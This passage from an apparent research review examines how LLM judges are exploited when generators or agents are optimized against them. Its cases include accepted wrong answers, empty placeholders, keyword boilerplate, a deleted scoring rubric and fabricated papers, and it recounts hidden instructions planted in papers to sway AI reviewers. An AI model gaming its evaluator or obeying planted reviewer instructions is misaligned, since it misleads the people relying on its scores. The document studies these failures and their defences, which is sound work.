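The size of the error depends on how many answers are good. In the notation used earlier for errors entering an archive, π is the share of good artifacts, and t and f are the rates at which the judge accepts good and bad ones. The judge's approval rate then exceeds the true share by

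(1 − π)f − π(1 − t),

which is never more than 1 − π. With 20% of answers correct, the excess could reach 80 points, and Zhou observed 74. When the models reasoned at length and got most answers right, it was only 9 to 13 points. A search that has moved into territory where few proposals are worthwhile therefore has more room for this kind of inflation.

Stronger judges and judges from other families gave limited protection. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after the first round of training, in the mildest of three runs. Of these judges, the training used only Qwen3-4B.

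| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all approving | 44% | 55% |

Using judges from all three families as the training reward did not help either. The generator learned to satisfy them together, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Several judges may share a weakness, which matters for the earlier suggestion that a search could use a panel of judges to represent a range of tastes.

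The order in which the judge worked made much more difference. When the judge was told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems on its own, so it had the necessary ability but did not use it when shown a plausible answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found a much smaller gain. Answering the question first improved their rejection of wrong answers by only 13% in relative terms.

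This remedy is hard to apply to judgments of interest because a judge cannot work out in advance how interesting an unseen task should be. Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could commit to a rubric or an executable test beforehand, but leaves this to future research.

### Stronger judges and weaker generators

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether keeping the judge well ahead of the generator avoids the problem. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using judges with 0.6 to 8 billion. Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judges saw the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer.

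The next table shows what happened to the smaller generator over 150 training steps, measured on 200 problems outside the training set.

| Judge | Answers approved, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
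| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Every judge approved more answers after training, but none made the generator detectably more accurate. The larger judge in each family did less damage, but size predicted damage poorly across families. Even the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. It approved one solution from the 1.5B generator that was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

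Wang also tried rewarding correct answers directly. This raised the 1.5B generator's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not detectably improve the 0.5B generator's. Since the smaller model's accuracy hardly changed under this reward, its large drops in the other runs can be attributed to the judges, though its failure to improve cannot.

Wang compared two pairings to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its lead over the generator. A 3B judge paired with a 0.5B generator had the larger lead, while a 7B judge paired with a 1.5B generator was the better judge. The 3B judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge. Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUROC at the start also tended to be fooled less in the end (correlation −0.69). This suggests that a large lead over the generator doesn't make up for a mediocre judge, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the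 two explanations statistically.

### Which weakness the generator finds

A developer who knows a judge's weaknesses might want to repair the most dangerous one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that the pattern the judge accepts most often is not necessarily the most dangerous. A generator must also produce the pattern often enough for training to reinforce it. They defined a pattern's exposure as

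exposure = Npf,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the generator's answers that follow the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 1% and is accepted 90% of the time earns only 2.3, so the first should take over sooner.

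The task was mathematics with whole-number answers, and the generator was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The judges had an easier job than in the previous experiments because they saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the generator's answer matched it. Some still accepted answers with no content, such as stray symbols or bare assertions of correctness. The researchers studied 14 such patterns with seven judges in 36 main training runs.

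A pattern counted as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of patterns in which one was more frequent and the other had a higher acceptance rate. Exposure correctly predicted which was exploited first in all six.

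Accuracy in ordinary use was a poor predictor of whether a judge would be exploited. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge accepted some of the empty patterns far more often. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger judge, accepted almost exclusively one of the 14 patterns, but it accepted that one on 85% of the problems, a weakness that a validation set without the pattern would have missed.

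Exploitation occurred on problems that the original generator solved about 17% of the time, but not on those it solved about 76% of the time. On hard problems, few honest answers earn a reward, so a fake answer that the judge accepts gets a larger advantage within its group. An idea generator working on a subject where good ideas are rare could face the same conditions.

These patterns appeared only 19 times in 174,760 answers from the original generator, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Their method predicts which known weakness would be exploited first, not how often exploitation arises naturally. Using it on new kinds of artifacts would require a list of the judge's weaknesses on them, which is difficult to make before the artifacts exist.

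### Training a generator of research ideas

In *Debate as Reward*, the case closest to automated research, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to propose ideas in response to research questions. They took each question from an accepted AI paper. GPT-OSS-120B compared the generated idea with the paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the main method matched and 0 if it did not. They had the judge measure similarity to a known solution because they considered language models better at recognizing similarity than novelty.

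In one failed version of the training, the average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the data, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh. The researchers read the rewarded outputs and found that the generator had learned to write empty placeholders instead of ideas. The judge had the question and the target abstract in its prompt, so it supplied the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and rewarded the generator.

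A novelty judge without a target abstract could not make exactly this mistake, but it might still credit a vague proposal with details that it doesn't contain. An open-ended search could then fill its archive with proposals whose interesting parts appear only in the judge's reasoning.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 versions of the judge's instructions. In their final design, two copies of the model break the idea and the abstract into their main components and challenge each other's comparison. A third copy reads the discussion and decides. To test the designs, seven experts labeled 177 combinations of question, abstract and generated idea, including some from runs in which the generator had exploited the judge. In the table, recall is the share of matching ideas that the judge accepted.

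| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Comparison in stages, modeled on peer review | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The final judge made no false approvals in five runs, but it rejected 70% of the matching ideas and was less accurate overall than the single verdict. The researchers accepted this because false rewards train the generator to exploit the judge's errors, whereas the generator can try again after a false rejection. In OMNI-EPIC, however, a rejected task is not recorded in the archive, so with a judge this strict the search could lose many good starting points.

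The perfect precision is also uncertain because it rests on few approvals. The reported recall and accuracy imply that the final judge accepted only about 17 of the 177 ideas. Even with no errors in 17 approvals, the true error rate among approvals could be as high as about 16%. The researchers also used this same validation set to choose the best-scoring judge from many designs, so its score is probably somewhat too high.

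Training with the improved reward seems to have produced better ideas. On 30 open questions from doctoral students, experts who did not know the source of each idea rated the trained model's proposals 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, against 2.83 for the untrained model's, but slightly lower for feasibility, at 3.13 against 3.29. Training may not account for the whole difference, because the trained model picked the most novel of ten attempts at each question, while the untrained model apparently made only one. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward might favor proposals that resemble known work, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to find ideas unlike known work.

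### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A system can also exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running agents that reviewed contracts and assessed code. One language model rewrote an agent's instructions, another judged the results, and the system kept changes that raised the score.

In one case, the judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The rewriting model found, without being told, that the judge favored certain terms, and it instructed the agent to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

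The same thing can happen when developers tune a judge to agree with people. Wahi adjusted a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it gave exactly the expected score 80% of the time. With the same instructions, the judge did so only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. If the full set included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model tuned to match their scores had labeled the rest. Part of the drop in agreement could therefore come from errors in those labels. The result still shows that high agreement on a small tuning sample can be a poor guide to agreement elsewhere.

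Rewriting the scoring rules over four further rounds did not improve the judge. Leaving the rules unchanged but asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was only five directories, but the change took almost no effort.

Faults in the software around a judge can be exploited too. In an early version of the system, the rewriting model deleted the judge's scoring rules, which made the judge's replies unusable, so the software gave everything a default score of 3. Because most of the expected scores were near the middle, this reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken instructions as an improvement.

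Wahi now lets simple mechanical checks overrule the judge. In roughly 50 rounds of optimization, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The system also includes canary cases, which no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. An open-ended search could similarly give the judge occasional artifacts that people know to be worthless. If the judge began to approve them, the developers would know that something had gone wrong, though rejecting them would not show that the judge could recognize new kinds of worthless artifacts.

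### Papers about invented experiments

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fabricated papers could deceive model reviewers. GPT-5 wrote AI papers around invented results, using strategies such as exaggerating improvements, choosing favorable comparisons, and making the statistics look rigorous. Three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper. The generator received no feedback from the reviewers, so the experiment did not measure what training against them could achieve.

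The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. At the threshold that best reproduced the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%, the reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the strategy. At a looser threshold, above which a real paper would have at least an even chance of acceptance, they accepted 49% to 82%. Exaggerating improvements was the most successful strategy at both thresholds.

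Li and colleagues found that simulated reviewers favor machine-written papers. This bias may explain part of these rates, since the study did not compare them with rates for honest papers by the same generator.

The reviewers often flagged problems in papers they still scored as acceptable. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern for 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers. But o3, which raised such concerns most often of the three, still gave acceptable scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. A search that uses only the judge's final score would miss these warnings.

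Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. When they did this as part of a normal review, o3 classified 67% of the papers correctly, o4-mini 46% and GPT-4.1 50%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the check also raised the acceptance rate from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold. When detection was the only task, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may detect fabrication better.

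### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers telling AI tools to review them favorably. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) found such instructions in 17 preprints whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. According to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*, some researchers defended the practice as a countermeasure against reviewers who rely on AI. According to Nature, as cited by Academica, nobody knew how often language-model reviewers obey such instructions.

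ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, responded in a 2025 statement that hiding instructions to obtain a favorable review is scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden reviewers to use language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). An author who tries to bribe a reviewer likewise does wrong whether or not the reviewer is allowed to accept bribes. The statement allowed hidden text meant to detect reviewers who use a language model.

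Conference organizers have since used that method themselves. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes hidden instructions that the organizers of ICML 2026 and NeurIPS, another large AI conference, placed in submitted papers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports detecting 506 reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

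Sara Atito, an AI researcher who found the hidden text in papers she was reviewing, told The Transmitter that it was a "poor mechanism" and would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Shah, who led the effort at ICML, defended it as practical.

The detections also give some evidence on the question Nature left open. This method catches a reviewer only if the language model follows the hidden instructions, so models presumably followed them in many of the 506 cases. But the organizers wanted to expose the use of a model rather than change its verdict, and they could not count the models that ignored the instructions. The figures therefore do not show how often a hidden request for praise succeeds.

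A judge used in a search could also encounter instructions in the work it evaluates. OMNI-EPIC's judge reads each task's program code, which can contain comments in plain language. Nobody has reported its generator writing instructions to the judge, but several of the empty answers that Lyu and colleagues studied were statements or commands directed at the grader. A generator trained on the judge's score could learn to produce such text without anyone intending it.

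## What happened when favoured ideas were carried out

Most of the tests so far compare a judge's opinions with people's, so they can't show whether the ideas people liked would have worked. Carrying out an idea provides a different standard. If reviewers dislike a method that then beats the alternatives, they misjudged its prospects, and so did any model that learned to agree with them. This standard would be especially useful for work unlike anything in the training data, because people may have no reliable opinion of it.

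Carrying out an idea tests whether it works more directly than whether it is interesting. Adjusting a setting may make a program slightly faster without teaching anyone anything, while a failed experiment can change what a field works on next. Choosing good ideas takes at least three abilities: predicting whether an idea will work, recognizing whether somebody has already had it, and anticipating whether it will lead to new lines of research. A judge could be good at one of these and poor at the others.

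### How The AI Scientist chooses its ideas

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers, carries out the ideas it proposes. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described the first version, which extends a small machine-learning program that people supply. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads an archive of earlier ideas and proposes a new one, with a plan for testing it.
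2. The same model rates the idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
3. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, in up to ten rounds, and discards the idea if it is too similar to published work.
4. A coding assistant changes the program and runs up to five rounds of experiments.
5. The system writes a paper, and an automated reviewer scores it.

In Sakana's AI Scientist, the literature search matters more than the ratings of interestingness. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the system independently and found that these ratings had no apparent effect on later steps. Agent Laboratory, a similar system, has no novelty check and scores only the finished paper, according to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026).

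The search was also lenient. Lu and colleagues had several models propose improvements to a small diffusion model, a program that generates data by gradually removing noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49 of its 51 ideas as novel, and Llama 3.1 405B passed 31 of 51. Each model assessed only its own ideas, so the figures do not show which model's ideas were more original.

In the original design, reviews of finished papers go into the archive and inform later ideas. To save time, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for these reviews, and the average review score did not fall. Their experiments therefore did not test whether the system could learn from its results which ideas are worth pursuing.

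In one case, the model proposed processing data at two scales at once and rated its idea 9 out of 10 for interestingness. The method reduced the error on one dataset by 12.8%, but on another the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the machine-written paper reported as a "3.3% improvement". Lu and colleagues agreed that the method generally produced better samples but doubted the paper's explanation of why, so the idea may have worked for a different reason from the one that made it sound interesting.

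### How the automated reviewer was validated

Lu and colleagues tested the automated reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of the ICLR conference. The 2024 reviewer used GPT-4o, whose training data could have included the test papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Nature, 2026) used a newer reviewer based on o4-mini, which writes five reviews of a paper and then combines them into a decision. They tested it on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and on papers from 2025, after the model's training data ends.

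In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing would give 50%. The human figures show how well two separate NeurIPS committees agreed on the same papers.

| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | Accepted papers it rejects | Rejected papers it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 52% | 17% |
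| GPT-4o | ICLR 2022 | 65% | 39% | 31% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 17% | 45% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 66% | 17% | 52% |

The newer reviewer's balanced accuracy was three points lower on papers it could not have seen, a difference within the margin of error. Gangloff's test on recent theorems also showed little sign that models do worse on later work.

On the 2025 papers, the reviewer and the human committee have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite errors. The committee rejects about half of the good papers, and the reviewer accepts about half of the bad ones. If one paper in ten deserved acceptance, 24% of the committee's accepted papers would deserve it, compared with only 15% of the reviewer's. When good papers are scarce, an archive built on the reviewer's decisions would therefore contain more bad work. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because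 the papers came from different conferences.

The validation tested the reviewer on conference submissions, but the system uses it on machine-written papers. Model reviewers can favor machine-written text and accept invented results. Lu and colleagues also used the reviewer's scores to argue that The AI Scientist improves as the models behind it improve. The release date of the underlying model accounted for about half of the variation in scores, a trend that either better research or more polished writing would produce.

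Another version of the reviewer erred the other way, by being too strict. Beel and colleagues gave the 2024 system ten papers written by people, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine, including four of the accepted papers. Ten papers are too few to measure accuracy, but the result suggests that strictness can vary greatly with the model and the setup. Model reviewers may also be assessing technical validity more than interest. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they concentrate on validity and focus less on novelty than experts do.

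### A paper that passed peer review

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that no longer needs a human-written starting program. It starts with a broad topic and searches the literature while forming an idea. It then tries many versions of the experiment in parallel, and a language model picks the most promising ones to develop. These experiments have already produced results, so the model has more information than it would have from a proposal.

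With the organizers' permission, the developers submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, three typical submissions would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time, so the result does not show whether the system was better or worse than a typical author.

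It shows even less about the system's judgment of ideas, because people did much of the choosing. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and Yamada and colleagues picked three. They ran each one several times and submitted the best resulting paper.

The accepted paper was based on an idea that failed. The system had proposed penalizing a neural network when its internal representations changed too much between steps, and predicted that this would help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty did not help and sometimes did harm, but the workshop was about negative results, and the reviewers found the analysis informative. A judge that correctly predicted the failure might have discarded an idea that led to a publishable paper.

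Peer review was a limited check here too. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the overlap.

### Known ideas that passed as new

Beel and colleagues tested whether The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, recognizes prior work. They asked it to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest products or films. They supplied two starting ideas, and it proposed ten more. It labeled all 12 as novel.

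Several of the ideas were already well known, including micro-batching, which means training on small groups of examples at a time. One of the starting ideas, e-fold cross-validation, had already been published under that name, in papers in the database that the system searched. Beel and colleagues blame the checker's reliance on matching keywords. The checker did not approve everything automatically, since it had sometimes labeled ideas as not novel in earlier trials. Sternlicht and colleagues found that the same checker was still unreliable with newer models.

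Five of the system's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. The test of e-fold cross-validation was meant to compare several settings but used the same one every time. A failed run may therefore be better evidence about the code than about the idea, which limits how much an automated system can learn from its own results.

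In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi looked for reuse more systematically. They asked 13 experts to examine 50 machine-written research documents on the assumption that someone had copied them. Ten were papers that the developers of The AI Scientist had showcased, and 40 were proposals from the idea generator in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study led by Chenglei Si.

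The experts scored each document from 1, completely original, to 5, a direct copy of the method in one or two earlier papers. A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm every score of 4 or 5. These authors confirmed the scores for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% when Gupta and Pruthi included documents for which they could not reach the authors. The confirmed cases included three of the ten papers from The AI Scientist.

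The method in one showcased proposal matched a published paper's method step by step but used different vocabulary. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", for example, became a "resonance graph". The experts in Si's study had reviewed this proposal without noticing the resemblance.

Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling experts to expect copying may have biased them. The original authors reduced four of the scores by two points or more, which suggests it did, although the final figures include these corrections. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison. Experts told to expect copying might have found much borrowing in human proposals too, so the 24% does not show that machines reuse ideas more often than people.

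Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could find the copying. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognized the copying about 89% of the time when given a proposal together with its source. When they had to search Semantic Scholar for the source, Claude succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. The commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of the copies in a sample of 36 proposals. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test did not measure false alarms.

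Finding the right paper was harder than recognizing the resemblance, and an open-ended search that retrieves neighbors from its archive could have the same problem.

### Forty-three ideas carried out by researchers

The study led by Si compared 49 researchers' ideas about language processing with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts rated the machine-written ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers' ideas, though slightly less feasible. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested what happened when people carried such ideas out.

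Forty-three researchers each carried out one idea from a set of 24 written by machines and 19 written by people. They chose topics they knew and received a random idea within those topics, without being told its source. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and could change experimental details but not the central method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

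The table compares average scores out of 10 before and after the work. The last two columns give the correlation between an idea's score before and its score after.

| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | Machine ideas, before → after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, machine ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
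| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Machine ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on every measure before they were carried out, but their scores fell significantly further afterwards. They ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, though none of the final differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study is good evidence that the machine ideas were initially overrated, but weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

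Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. With a finished paper, they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, took too much computation, or had weak comparisons. Practical compromises explain only a little of the drop. The researchers used automatic scoring for six machine ideas that had called for human evaluators, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

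The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain. The central method had not changed, and an experiment cannot show whether somebody had the idea before. Different reviewers scored the proposals and the papers, and those who read the papers may have looked more closely at earlier work. They may also have let disappointing results lower their opinion of the idea. Changes in novelty and overall scores were closely correlated (0.81). If disappointing results did lower the novelty scores, then human novelty scores partly measure how promising an idea looks, and a model trained on them would learn to confuse the two.

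The correlations also suggest that the experts could barely tell which ideas would turn out well, but 24 machine ideas are too few for a precise estimate. The correlation of 0.17 for effectiveness is compatible with anything from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the experts may have had some foresight. More reviews per idea might also have revealed a stronger relationship by averaging out disagreement among reviewers.

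These results mostly concern human judges. The idea generator used a language model to rank its proposals in a tournament, but Si and colleagues did not have the losing proposals carried out, so we can't tell whether the ranking helped. The ideas also covered only ways of prompting language models, and the model that wrote them dates from 2024.

### Predicting results before the experiment

If experts predict results poorly, a model might do better. Si and colleagues suggest training one to estimate how effective an idea will be, and they cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025) that draws on papers with known results. A developer could use the predictions to filter ideas or to reward a model that generates them. But published papers report more successes than failures, so a predictor trained on them might learn too little about how ideas fail.

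*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) provides recent evidence that models can judge untried ideas. It uses two benchmarks for which other researchers had already run every experiment and tabulated the results. NAS-Bench-201 covers designs for small neural networks, and HPOBench covers training settings. A typical claim is that a certain change to a network helps less when one of its connections is missing. The tables show whether the claim holds on all three datasets by a minimum margin. Only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201 are true, and only 41 of the 296 about HPOBench.

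Several models estimated the probability that each claim was true without seeing the tables. The AUROC measures how well these estimates ranked true claims above false ones.

| Model | NAS-Bench-201 | HPOBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The two strongest models predicted these results well. Both benchmarks have been public for about five years, though, so the models may have learned from papers about them. The claims are also new combinations of a few familiar components rather than a new kind of idea.

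#### Choosing claims that other models doubt

A claim can be true and obvious, so Yang and Shi also measured how often a set of claims was true beyond what a panel of other models expected. Let T be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let π be the panel's probability for it, adjusted to match how often such claims are true. The score for a set of claims is

R = Σ (T − π).

A true claim earns 0.7 if the panel considered it 30% likely, but only 0.1 if the panel considered it 90% likely. A false claim that the panel considered 90% likely loses 0.9.

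The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201. In the successful method, Sonnet drafted 30 claims and then selected ten in a separate step. Its instructions were to keep claims that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to consider less than 50% likely. Yang and Shi wrote down their criteria for success before running the tests.

| How the ten claims were chosen | R per set |
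|---|---|
| Ask for ten claims directly | 1.10 |
| Draft 30, keep the ten most likely to be true | 0.91 |
| Draft 30, keep ten at random | 1.32 |
| Draft 30, keep those that Sonnet believes and others would doubt | 2.87 |

The share of true claims also rose slightly, from 79% with direct generation to 83%. This is encouraging because a model picked out claims that were both true and unexpected without access to any results.

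It is less clear how Sonnet did this. When Yang and Shi asked it separately for the probability of each claim, its estimates did not separate true claims from false ones within the drafted sets, and it rated most of the claims it had kept below the 55% threshold. Much of the gain came from a few recurring claims. Removing the ten that contributed most reduced the advantage over direct generation from 1.77 to 0.07. Part of the gain came from avoiding false claims that the panel expected to be true, rather than from finding surprising truths. When Yang and Shi applied the same rule to GPT-6 Astra's claims, the rule did better than choosing the most likely claims on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench.

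#### Optimizing for a judge's opinion

Yang and Shi also optimized the generator's instructions to raise the scores that a judge, Claude Opus 5.5, gave each set of claims for novelty and quality. These scores rose for all three generators tested, but the share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%.

The optimized instructions prohibited two types of claim as obvious to experts, but these were the types most often true. The shift to other types does not explain the whole decline in the share of true claims. On HPOBench, 35% to 43% of the optimized claims were true, compared with 80% to 96% of directly generated claims of the same type.

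Before the optimization, the judge gave higher quality ratings to sets with more true claims, so its ratings partly reflected truth. It also gave higher novelty ratings to sets of claims that the panel doubted. Optimizing the sum of the two ratings allowed novelty to rise while the claims became less often true. When GPT-6 Astra judged the same claims, it rated the optimized ones higher for novelty and lower for quality in all six comparisons. However, Yang and Shi tested only one set of optimized instructions.

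Some experimentation can help where a judge's opinion is unreliable. Yang and Shi let GPT-6 Astra choose 100 small experiments and read the results before making its claims. On both benchmarks, HPOBench and NAS-Bench-201, it scored about 1.4 points higher on R than when they shuffled the results. But on HPOBench, asking for 40 claims at once worked equally well and used less computation. On NAS-Bench-201, the experiments led the model to make riskier claims, and the share that were true fell from 69% to 50%.

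### Surprise and new directions

Another approach is to reward a finding for changing what a model believes. According to Yang and Shi, a system for open-ended discovery called AutoDiscovery does this with Bayesian surprise. In its standard form, for a hypothesis that is either true or false, Bayesian surprise is

p₁ log₂(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) log₂((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)),

where p₀ is the probability the model gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence and p₁ is the probability afterward. An experiment that moves the model from 30% to 90% scores about 1.15 bits, and one that moves it from 80% to 90% scores about 0.05. A move from 70% down to 10% also scores 1.15, so refuting a plausible hypothesis is worth as much as confirming an unlikely one. Under Yang and Shi's measure, by contrast, a false claim always costs points.

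Bayesian surprise needs no human opinion of the finding, which is an advantage in unfamiliar domains. But it depends on the model's prior probabilities, so a fact that every specialist knows can score highly if the model has not learned it. Where the model has no relevant knowledge, it may assign every hypothesis a probability of about 50%, and then any decisive result scores nearly one bit, however trivial. The search could then collect arbitrary facts, much as a search for novelty collects television static.

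A finding can also be surprising and true without being fruitful. Few people would care whether a particular change to a small neural network helps less when one connection is missing, even if every model had predicted the wrong result. Yang and Shi measured surprise only relative to other models, not to experts or the scientific literature.

There is much less evidence on whether a judge can predict which ideas will open new directions. Gangloff found that once a mathematical definition's current use was known, its form did not improve predictions of its later use. Yang and Shi also cite work by Jiang (2026) in which ideas that judges rated as more novel tended to fare worse in hindsight. Several participants in the execution study by Si and colleagues later developed their projects into paper submissions. Recording what other researchers build on such projects would test this ability more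 directly, but it would take years.
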